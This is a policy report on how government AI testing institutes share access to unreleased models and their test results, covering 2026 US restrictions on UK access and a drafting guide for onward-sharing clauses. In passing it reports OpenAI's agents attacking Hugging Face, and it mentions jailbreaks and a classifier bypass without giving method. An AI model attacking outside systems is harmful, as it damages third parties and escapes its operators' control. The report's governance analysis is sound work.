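The institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a joint project that followed from the network's work on agents. According to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they combined the scenarios, software and scoring criteria each had developed to test whether agents leak sensitive information during 12 routine tasks. They described the project as a way to share expertise as well as obtain results.

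Britain's 2026 memorandum with Australia also provides for sharing best practices for testing. British testers would not need to involve any developer to explain how they design a hacking test, but they would have to check their agreement with the company before using an unreleased model's results as an example.

Sharing is harder when the testing method is secret, as it might be for a test of knowledge about biological weapons. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to keep its contents hidden from the parties using it. The setup was meant to hide the questions from Anthropic and the model's inner workings from the testers. Each party could approve or refuse the computations.

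In principle, a foreign institute could use such a system to test a model without ever holding a copy, and the developer would give its consent through the software. The trial is only modest evidence that this would work in practice. It used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and questions that were also public, so no participant had confidential material to protect.

### Four routes compared

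The documented cases follow four routes, though a single project can use several. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, combined parallel access with some exchange of findings. The entries on permission are partly inferred.

| Route | What the recipient learns | Whose permission is needed | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding results | What the first institute found and chose to send | The first institute's, and the developer's if the agreement or the law requires it | Unreleased capabilities, flaws in safeguards, and attack code if the institute sends transcripts |
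| Parallel access | Whatever its own tests reveal | The developer's, separately for each government | Logins, copies of the model or safeguard documents, now held in two countries |
| Joint testing of a released model | Shared results, often with transcripts | The participating institutes', within the model's licence or terms of use | Private test questions and harmful outputs, but few of the developer's secrets |
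| Sharing methods only | How to run a test, but nothing about a particular model | That of the institute that built the method, and the developer's if it contains confidential details | Test questions that developers could train on, or safeguard details built into the test |

For an unreleased model, parallel access gives the developer the most control. The developer can sign different terms with each government, withhold a document from one of them, and revoke either government's access. The receiving government also gets better evidence, because it can repeat a test that gave a surprising result or try one that its partner never considered. But parallel access duplicates work and adds a second place from which the model could leak.

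But parallel access lasts only as long as the developer is willing to grant it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the US government had also asked developers that year to hold back access. A government in Britain's position then has to wait for the release or ask an ally for results. Forwarding is therefore likely to matter most when the developer or its home government has a reason to object to it.

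### Whether developers had to consent

No publicly documented case involves an institute forwarding results against a developer's wishes, or a developer blocking a transfer that an institute wanted to make. This is weak evidence that institutes always ask developers before forwarding results, because the institutes and companies announced the known cases themselves and would have little reason to publicize a dispute. A transfer that the developer opposed or never learned about would probably not appear among those cases.

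The joint tests also do not show whether developers allow institutes to share test material with each other. A developer that gives a model to two institutes consents to both sets of tests, but it could still forbid the institutes to exchange transcripts, and an outsider could not tell this from the joint report. The network's exercises provide little evidence either, because they used openly available models and so produced little that the institutes would have needed a developer's permission to share.

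The April 2024 memorandum's reference to contracts is the strongest evidence against a single rule for every case. If sharing has to follow each contract, the need for consent can differ between companies, between two versions of the same company's agreement, and between types of information. NIST's general template may not resemble the testing agreements, but it illustrates differences between types of information, since it protects a company's safeguard design more strictly than it protects many test results.

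The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case is a precedent for forwarding results on an unreleased model to another government with the developer's knowledge, and probably its approval. It would be equally risky for an institute to cite the case as authority for forwarding results without asking and for a developer to assume from it that an institute must ask every time.

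## Access withheld from foreign testers in 2026

Even with a developer's consent, a foreign government can test a model only if the developer's home government doesn't block it. In 2024 this hardly mattered, because the US institute planned to work with the British one. In 2026 foreign testers lost, or reportedly lost, access to American models several times, and the developer did not always make the decision.

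### Orders, requests and a developer's own choice

If the US Commerce Department uses its export control powers to order a developer not to give foreigners access to a model, the developer breaks the law by sharing it, whatever it has promised a foreign institute. A developer can legally refuse a government request to withhold access, though it may worry about annoying officials who also control its exports and buy its products. If no government has intervened, the developer decides for itself whether to share the model.

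A government order usually becomes public quickly because customers notice it. Outsiders have a much harder time telling a government request from a developer's own choice, because in both cases the foreign institute doesn't receive the model and nobody has to explain why. A developer may also withhold a model because it expects an objection that no official has yet made.

### Claude Mythos in the spring

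When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France and Japan did not receive it for that purpose, and no EU institution did either. By mid-June, however, the European Commission had gained access to Anthropic's latest models.

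Anthropic appears to have made this selection itself. In August, Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had until then decided which companies and government agencies received early access. A European government that wanted to test Mythos in April therefore had to take its complaint to Anthropic, and could cite an agreement only if it had signed one.

### The export control order of June

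By June Anthropic had two newer models: Mythos 5, for approved users, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter.

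The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. The department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as the discovery of a jailbreak that worked only in limited circumstances.

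Anthropic had consented to foreign use of the two models, but its home government made it withdraw access. The part of the order that RUSI quotes has no exception for allied governments or for safety testing. Read literally, it would even have barred a British tester on exchange at CAISI from using the models in the United States.

The order also did not depend on the voluntary framework that President Trump had set up ten days earlier. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) notes that his executive order contained no mechanism for stopping a release. The Commerce Department acted under a separate authority, which the senators describe as infrequently used. A developer that joins a voluntary framework should therefore not assume that the government has given up its compulsory powers.

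This time Europeans complained about Washington. The Commission said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens, and that the models offered significant benefits for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a later Financial Times article, reports that foreign governments accused the United States of punishing its allies. It also reports that the Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

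### Requests to limit releases

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

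OpenAI made this decision, but under pressure. A competitor had just lost all its customers for two models overnight, and the same source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet, and comments that working with the government on a launch did not seem "all that voluntary".

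The request covered the whole launch and did not target foreign testers. In August, two unnamed people told CNBC that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected organisations access to the companies' most capable cyber models. Such a requirement could affect foreign testers more directly. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this report with the White House's position that participation is voluntary. Benzinga reports that an administration official also said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

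Both accounts could be accurate if companies submit their lists voluntarily and then follow the government's advice. Neither makes clear whether a foreign testing institute would count as a partner. If so, the US government may already have had a say in which institutes received restricted models by the time Anthropic released its next one.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Next Web had not verified the report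 itself.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since confirmed the lack of access in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee had been pressing him for a meeting about AI and the future of the workforce. In a letter of 7 September, its chair complained that the committee had waited almost two months for the meeting, and did not mention Mythos (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

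De Zoete's letter said that Anthropic had made clear when it released the model that "no organisations outside of the US had access". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes this passage and another, in which UK AISI said it was in daily conversation with Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test major developers' models. The letter is good evidence that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, but not of the reason, because it only repeats what Anthropic had announced.

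Anthropic's announcement doesn't make the reason clear either. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests the government had some influence over when foreigners would get the model. But a rule about who may use a model doesn't necessarily apply to a testing institute, and UK AISI had tested earlier models before any customer had them.

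Nobody has publicly established why Anthropic withheld the model. Minval Politika relays an unnamed source's claim that some British officials suspected the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but had no confirmation. According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid a second export control order, or may have had a practical reason, such as too little time. It did not withhold all its models from foreign governments, since in September it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

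OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a different outcome in the same week. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested it before its public release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same home government, so the difference may well have come from the developers. It is also possible that US testers had finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, or that officials treated the two models differently.

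British officials were worried well before they knew why access had been withheld. Citing an August report in the Financial Times, Minval Politika says the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain after Mythos 5.1 that only Washington would review frontier AI.

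### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The request is therefore well supported by sources in both governments, but no named official or company has confirmed it.

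The reason the senior official gave Politico was that "they're American companies" and that the administration had treated every new frontier model the same way. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

This claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the scope of releases was entirely up to the companies. The claim could still fit with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, because the policy as described was that the United States should go first, and American testers may have finished before the British ones began. The policy resembles the period of exclusive US access that Protect Democracy described in the voluntary framework. ONCD may have been applying that rule, but no official has said so publicly.

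It is also uncertain what UK AISI lost. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had all launched on 22 September. By the time Politico published, UK AISI could presumably use the released versions as a customer. The request could still have deprived it of a test before release and a version with fewer safeguards. Kelly writes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but a request to withhold a model doesn't prove that the company complied. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

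### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, American developers could now give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, made the first on-the-record statement the next day. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said the government had worked with the US government and the laboratories "to retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before their release. He said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new model. He credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the United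 Nations General Assembly.

His word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost its access. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss. Some press accounts go further than the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the administration had "blocked" all testing bodies outside the United States and that UK AISI had resumed its tests, whereas Politico had reported a request to two companies about one institute.

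The testing of Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the reversal worked. The reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so Google may have been free to share the model throughout. Narayan did not list the other models under test. The tests may also have come after a more limited release, since The Tribune says they took place before Google released the technology "more widely".

The terms of the reversal are not public. American officials may still want to finish their own review first, and The Telegraph's report concerned only UK AISI, so the institutes of Canada and Japan cannot rely on it. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation.

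Access to at least one of the two companies' models seems to have continued. UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before the model was released in November, though OpenAI may have supplied it before the reversal. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI appears to have announced that the institute received Mythos 5.1.

| Case | On the record | From unnamed sources | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic limited access to selected organisations | None needed | Anthropic, as far as is known |
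| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | The Commerce Department's order and its lifting | None needed | The US government, by order |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI limited its release | The White House request and OpenAI's agreement | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Mythos 5.1, September | UK AISI did not have it | Suspicion of a US request | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AISI tested it before release | None needed | OpenAI agreed. Any US role is unknown |
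| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September | The companies released them on 22 September | The ONCD request, with Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have agreed | Not established, nor is it certain that both companies complied |
| Access from October | UK AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon and other models | The reversal of the request | Google for Argon. The terms for others are unknown |

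### Why Britain had no evident remedy

Britain could not cite any published promise that Anthropic had broken. The company's non-binding memorandum with the British government does not promise access to models. The unpublished testing-access agreements could contain a firmer commitment, but the British government has not publicly accused Anthropic of breaching any of them.

UK AISI could ask for Mythos 5.1, but British law gave it no power to demand access. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's work as scientific research when asked that October about binding regulatory functions.

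Some in Parliament doubt that this is enough. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The chair was concerned about the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, not about British access. The amendments to a cyber security bill that Narayan announced in October likewise deal with other matters, such as reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

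A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would strengthen UK AISI's position with most developers. It would have done little to secure access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model there and so had no British sales to lose.

A binding contract would have helped more, but how much would depend on whether the US government had ordered the developer to withhold access or only asked it to. If the government forbids a transfer by order, the developer can usually argue that the law prevented it from keeping its promise, and a British court would be unlikely to make it break American law. If the government only makes a request, the developer has a much weaker excuse, because it could lawfully have refused. A foreign institute with an enforceable right to access might therefore have a claim in a case like September's, but probably not in one like June's.

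Without such a right, Britain relied on persuasion. According to The Telegraph, Narayan lobbied for the reversal, and his account of the autumn's meetings supports this. Persuasion seems to have worked within weeks, but it gave Britain nothing it could enforce if access were withheld again.

### Withholding a model and stopping results

The June order and the September request both concerned access to the models, and none of these disputes was about forwarding results. As far as is publicly known, no official told CAISI to keep its findings from UK AISI, or told UK AISI what it could do with findings it already had.

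A government that cannot get a model learns nothing about it from its own testers, however generous its sharing agreements are. A restriction on forwarding results instead deprives the allies of the government that ran the tests, which has already learned what it needs to know. Withholding a model requires the developer's cooperation or an order against the developer, whereas the US government can stop CAISI from forwarding results by instructing its own staff.

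The request to hold back new models did not prevent UK AISI from publishing what it had learned from an older one. It published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico reported the request and about two weeks before the reversal. In June, likewise, UK AISI had finished its work on Mythos and Fable before the order cut off foreign access. The quoted part of the order contains nothing about returning or suppressing results.

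Losing access can nevertheless leave a government with less to share later. If UK AISI hadn't tested Astra, it would have had no Astra findings to share. In mid-October Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. They plan to improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", and to explore coordinated evaluations. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, covers exchanges on frontier capabilities but gives neither country a right to obtain an American model. Canada could learn about a model from British tests only if Britain had been able to test it and was free to share the findings.

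Forwarding test results could also partly make up for a delay in access. If CAISI had tested Opus 5.5 and sent UK AISI a summary, British officials would have known about the model's main dangers before its release, even without access to it. Whether CAISI could have sent a summary would have depended on its agreement with Anthropic and on its own superiors. No public report suggests that it offered to send one.

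### The argument over reviewing first

The security part of the American argument is stronger than the official's appeal to the companies' nationality, which explains why the US government can pressure the companies but not why it should. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software could find them in American systems, so defenders would benefit from a few weeks to repair those systems before more people have the model. The model could also leak from any additional government that has a login or a copy.

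The American argument may apply only weakly to UK AISI. Its testers run models against mock networks, have no reason to attack American ones, and had already worked with Mythos and Fable before release. British access would add some risk of a leak, but much less than a commercial launch would. The argument is stronger against wide early access for foreign customers, which is closer to what the June order stopped.

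Allied governments reply that they have systems to defend too. One critic quoted by The Irish Times said in June that export control was poorly suited to the administration's purpose because it kept the models from foreign governments when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that the risks "do not stop at national borders". If attackers break into a British bank or supplier, American companies that depend on it may suffer as well.

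Foreign testers can also help the developer. A later test can still find problems, but by then the developer can no longer change its safeguards before launch, as Ticong notes. UK AISI had contributed to such changes at both companies in 2025, so delaying its access until American officials are satisfied could leave a flaw in a product that Americans use.

If the American review ends two weeks before release, British testers can still do useful work, and American defenders have had their head start. If it ends on the day of release, Britain loses its pre-deployment test, even though the official policy was only that the United States should go first. The request, as Politico reported it, set no deadline for the review.

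## Writing and checking an onward-sharing clause

Governments' statements about cooperation leave the question of what may be shared, and with whom, to each institute's agreement with the developer. In the Seoul Statement of 2024, which led to the international network of institutes, the signatories wrote that cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, points out that they defined no specific mechanism. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, from November 2024, members plan to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate". An official who holds a developer's transcripts can't tell from these phrases whether she may email them abroad.

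Writing an onward-sharing clause for a testing agreement takes eight decisions: which items the clause covers, who may receive them, for what purpose, under which consent rule, by what deadline, how the recipient must protect them, what happens in an emergency, and what record the parties keep. The order matters because the parties can't sensibly choose a consent rule for "results" before agreeing on what counts as a result. No public testing agreement contains a clause to copy, so the drafting advice and sample wording below are this report's own analysis except where a source is named.

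### Items, recipients and purpose

Access, raw outputs, findings and methods are a good starting list of categories, but findings should be divided further because a capability score and a description of a weakness carry different risks. A workable definition of findings is "any statement about the model's abilities, weaknesses or behaviour that the institute derives from its access, whether or not it repeats the developer's information". NIST's general CRADA template doesn't settle who controls a weakness that testers find by trial and error, and the "whether or not" wording avoids that dispute.

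The definitions also need to account for the model's release date, since a definition that ignores it will be too loose before release or too strict afterwards. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the two institutes should pass to the international network. She sorts information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable system or misuse one. Evaluation standards and testing software are "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default. Pre-deployment results are "High Trust" until the model's release, so the institutes should keep them from the network but might share them with a close ally. After release, the same results move to a "Gray Area".

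Thurnherr also puts detailed test methods in the gray area, because they can include techniques for getting a model to show a dangerous ability. A clause that classes all "methods" as harmless would allow those techniques to be shared along with the scoring program.

The clause should identify recipients by office rather than by country. The American centre's name and reporting lines have changed recently, so permission to share with "the US institute and its successors" could allow sharing with people the developer never had in mind.

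In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest tiers of membership, with full access to shared resources only for countries that have an established institute and strong cybersecurity. They would share methods for national security tests only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Their advice, written before the network's first meeting, concerned its structure rather than contracts, but a negotiator could attach two similar lists of recipients to an agreement.

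The clause might define the purpose as "to assess and reduce risks to public safety and national security" and expressly exclude procurement and offensive hacking. Whether to exclude regulation is harder to decide. NIST lists guarding against burdensome foreign regulation among the American centre's tasks, so US negotiators may want to stop a partner from using findings to regulate an American company. A partner government could reasonably refuse a complete ban, since an official who learns that a model gives good advice on poisons can't forget it when she speaks to the health regulator. One compromise would let her warn the regulator that a risk exists but require the regulator to get its evidence from the developer.

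### Three consent rules

If the clause requires approval of each transfer, the institute must ask the developer every time and wait for a yes. Under advance approval, the agreement lists which information may go to which recipients, such as capability scores to the Canadian institute, and the institute may make any listed transfer without asking again. Under an objection rule, the institute tells the developer what it intends to send and to whom, and may send it if the developer has not objected by a deadline.

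#### Approval of each transfer

Developers have the most obvious reason to want this rule. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, observe that companies may not want institutes to share sensitive model data freely across several jurisdictions. A developer also can't judge how sensitive a finding is before seeing it, which is a reason to decide late whether it can be shared.

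Institutes can support the rule out of self-interest, giving up some sharing to keep their access to models. Thurnherr warns that a company may withhold information if it thinks an institute shares too widely, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they know test results will circulate.

A partner government has reasons to favor individual approval, though no source seems to set them out. If the developer has given written permission, the partner need not worry that it holds a finding it should not have. It also avoids annoying a company whose next model it may want to test.

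#### Advance approval

The developer's best argument for advance approval is convenience. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will not want to provide the same information repeatedly or go through many rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. If one institute's scores reach its allies automatically, the allies have less reason to ask for their own tests. This is a researcher's prediction about companies, though, and a developer that cares most about control may still prefer to deal with each government directly.

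Onward sharing appeals to institutes because they are short of staff. Thurnherr argues that sharing research and methods early lets partners avoid duplicating work and contribute sooner. Partner governments with no model of their own to test gain most because, as Adan and colleagues note, shared results can still keep them informed. In our analysis, a partner would also know what to expect from a list agreed in advance, so it could have a specialist ready to read the material.

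The rule's weakness is that the parties write the list before anyone knows what the tests will find. A "capability score" may seem routine when they list it, but it becomes sensitive if the model is the first to complete some kind of attack. Thurnherr acknowledges that results on some topics may be much more sensitive than results on others, and that her categories need splitting further. She also expects the framework to need frequent revision, partly because Britain and the United States might lose their advantage in information. The withheld models of 2026 suggest that she was right to worry about Britain losing its advantage.

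The nearest thing to a collective statement from developers comes from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, and could support either approach. It describes voluntary exchanges with government as informal, ongoing and "shaped by mutual agreement", which sounds like case-by-case approval, but it also calls for clearer frameworks and protections, which a list could provide. The statement covers what a developer tells a government, so it is only indirect evidence about what developers would let that government tell others.

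#### Sharing unless the developer objects

Thurnherr does not discuss objection deadlines, so the case for this rule is this report's analysis, not a position anyone has stated. Institutes and partner governments should support the rule most strongly, because a developer can no longer block a transfer by not answering an email. The developer's staff are busy in the weeks before a launch and can easily put off answering a foreign institute's question.

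An objection rule also benefits developers, because it gives them notice of a transfer and time to object, whereas with advance approval they may learn of it only afterwards. Developers will want a veto, but the institute will want objections limited to stated grounds, such as a trade secret or an unfixed weakness. The rule works badly for a small company without a lawyer on call, and it is dangerous for any item that can't be made safe again after a mistake.

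### Deadlines, duties, emergencies and records

The deadline for objections must fall well before the planned release, or disputes will end too late for anyone to use the information. The objection period should start when the institute sends notice to two named addresses at the company. If it started when the company acknowledged the notice, a slow company could postpone the deadline indefinitely. Requests for approval also need a reply date. The clause should state, for each item, whether the company's silence counts as consent. Silence might count as consent to share a score but not a transcript.

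Before it receives anything, the recipient should sign a secrecy undertaking owed directly to the developer. Otherwise the developer would have to rely on the first institute to complain on its behalf, and the institute might not want to quarrel with an ally. The clause should define "equal protection" by listing specific requirements: secure storage, named readers, a deletion date and a ban on further transfers except under the same rule. The term can't mean identical law, since Britain has no evident equivalent to the American Trade Secrets Act. The recipient should also explain how its own freedom of information law would apply to the item.

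Inspecting every country's security would be slow. Adan and colleagues propose formal protocols for secure sharing, and compare them with the Financial Action Task Force's role in helping national financial intelligence units exchange information. The protocols would have to cover the sender's security too, since the AI Security Institute has acknowledged that work on its own security is unfinished.

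An emergency provision covers cases where waiting for consent could cause serious harm, such as when testers discover that criminals are already using a weakness. It might allow the institute to share the minimum necessary information with whoever must act, provided the institute tells the developer within 24 hours. "Serious and imminent harm" is a reasonable trigger, but "national security" alone would be too broad because officials could apply it to almost any finding about hacking.

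Finally, the institute should log each transfer and let the developer read the log. Each entry should record the item, the model version, the recipient, the date, and the approval or expired deadline that allowed the transfer. The log lets the institute send corrections to everyone who needs them. For instance, when Singapore corrected its score in the network's pilot, anyone holding the old figure needed the new one.

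### A hypothetical: twelve decisions in ten working days

Suppose an institute outside the United States finishes testing an American developer's unreleased model on day 0. The developer plans to release it on day 10, counting only working days. The institute has transcripts containing attack code, a summary of a weakness in the safeguards, a capability score and a test method. It wants to share each of these four items with Partner A, which has its own testing agreement with the developer, with Partner B, which has none, and with the public, so there are twelve decisions to make.

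The developer wants the same things under every rule. It is content for Partner A to have all four items and for Partner B to have the score and the method. The public may have the method now and the score on release day. It does not want transcripts or an unfixed weakness to go any further. Its response times are also fixed:

- It can send a refusal or an objection within two days.
- It takes four days to approve a score or a method.
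- It takes 12 days to approve transcripts or a summary, because engineers must read them for safeguard details before the lawyers will sign.

The advance list matches the developer's wishes, and the institute sends listed items at once. Under the objection rule, the developer has until the end of day 5 to object, and on day 6 the institute sends everything the developer hasn't objected to. The developer can't finish reading the transcripts by the deadline, so it lets them go to Partner A unread and relies on Partner A's existing duty of secrecy.

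| Item | Recipient | Approval of each transfer | Advance approval | Objection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack transcripts | Partner A | Day 12 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Attack transcripts | Partner B | No | No | No |
| Attack transcripts | Public | No | No | No |
| Vulnerability summary | Partner A | Day 12 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Vulnerability summary | Partner B | No | No | No |
| Vulnerability summary | Public | No | No | No |
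| Capability score | Partner A | Day 4 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Capability score | Partner B | Day 4 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Capability score | Public | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Test method | Partner A | Day 4 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Test method | Partner B | Day 4 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Test method | Public | Day 4 | Day 0 | Day 6 |
| Total before release | | 5 | 7 | 7 |

With individual approval, Partner A gets the two most useful items two days after the release, even though the developer never objected to sending them. If the developer finished its review in eight days instead of 12, the total would rise to seven. A negotiator might therefore gain as much from a firm deadline for the developer's reply as from a different rule.

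The objection rule's total depends heavily on how the developer behaves. A cautious developer would object to every transcript and summary it had not finished reading, and the total would fall to five. If the notice went to someone on holiday and nobody objected, the institute would be free to send all twelve, including attack code to the public. A sensible institute would withhold the code, but the contract would not require it to.

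The parties could use different rules for different items. They could approve scores and methods in advance for both partners, the method for the public, and the summary for Partner A, while requiring individual approval for transcripts and for anything else going to the public before release. Six items would then arrive in time. Partner A would miss only the transcripts, and it could ask the developer for access to produce its own. This seems a better default than any single rule, because attack code would never be shared automatically and only one delivery would be late.

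### A home-government request to hold everything

Suppose that on day 2 the US government asks the developer not to let any information about the model leave the institute, much as ONCD reportedly asked two companies to hold back access in September 2026. The developer agrees. Under individual approval it refuses all the requests to share, and under the objection rule it objects to all twelve transfers before the deadline, so in both cases nothing arrives before release. Under advance approval, seven items have already left the institute, and the US request can stop only the publication of the score on day 10.

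A better definition would change those totals. The clause could exclude test methods that the institute built without the developer's information. The institute would then not need the developer's consent to share them, and the three method transfers could go ahead under any of the rules.

If the request had come before day 0, the seven advance approvals would have been useful only if the developer couldn't withdraw them. Developers will want a power to suspend the list, but if that power is unlimited, the list will save time in routine cases without helping the partner in a dispute. A partner government should therefore try to limit the power, perhaps by allowing suspension only when a legal order requires it, or by ending a suspension after ten days unless the developer renews it with reasons.

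The request does not bind the institute or its government, so they can still share whatever the agreement permits. An order might bind them, because American export rules can still apply to controlled technology after it has left the country. The institute would therefore need legal advice before relying on an old approval. If the testing institute belonged to the home government, officials could stop the transfers even if the developer had approved them.

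If a developer refuses, the clause should also require it to say either whether a government asked it to refuse or that it is not allowed to give its reason. Otherwise a partner government might not know whom to persuade, which seems to have been Britain's position over Mythos 5.1.

### How clauses fail, and how to notice

If a clause leaves findings undefined, a dispute usually starts when the institute sends an ally a score in a routine email, believing that it owns its own conclusions, and the developer complains of a leak. The parties can find this fault before signing by filling in the twelve-decision grid separately, using the draft, and then comparing answers. The wording is unclear wherever one side has written "yes" and the other "no".

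If silence counts as refusal, partners receive results after the model's release or never, even though nobody breaches the agreement. The problem would be visible in the log, which would contain many requests that ended at release and few that ended with a decision. Treating silence as permission is also risky, as the missed notice in the example suggests, so it should be the default only for items that would do little harm if they reached the wrong people.

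A summary can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. For example, before Anthropic fixed the weakness in its early classifier, a one-sentence description of the false claim that got past it would have revealed the attack. An institute can check for this by giving the summary to a tester who has not seen the transcripts. If the tester can reproduce the attack from it within a day, the summary needs the same protection as a transcript. In that case, the version for a partner might give only the type of weakness, its severity and whether the developer has fixed it.

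If the second recipient has no confidentiality duty of its own, the developer may not discover the problem until a detail of the safeguard appears in a third country's report or a newspaper. By then the developer can hold only the first institute responsible, and that institute may have followed its agreement exactly. An auditor could find the problem earlier by checking the log for transfers without a signed undertaking. This check takes minutes and doesn't require access to the secrets.

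If the clause has no emergency route, officials with an urgent warning to share will either spend a weekend looking for someone at the company who can consent, or telephone a colleague abroad and leave no record. The call may be the right thing to do, but without a record the developer can't warn its other customers or work out who knows about the weakness. A short exercise on a Friday afternoon, using an invented weakness, would show which outcome is likely.

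### Testing without handing over the model

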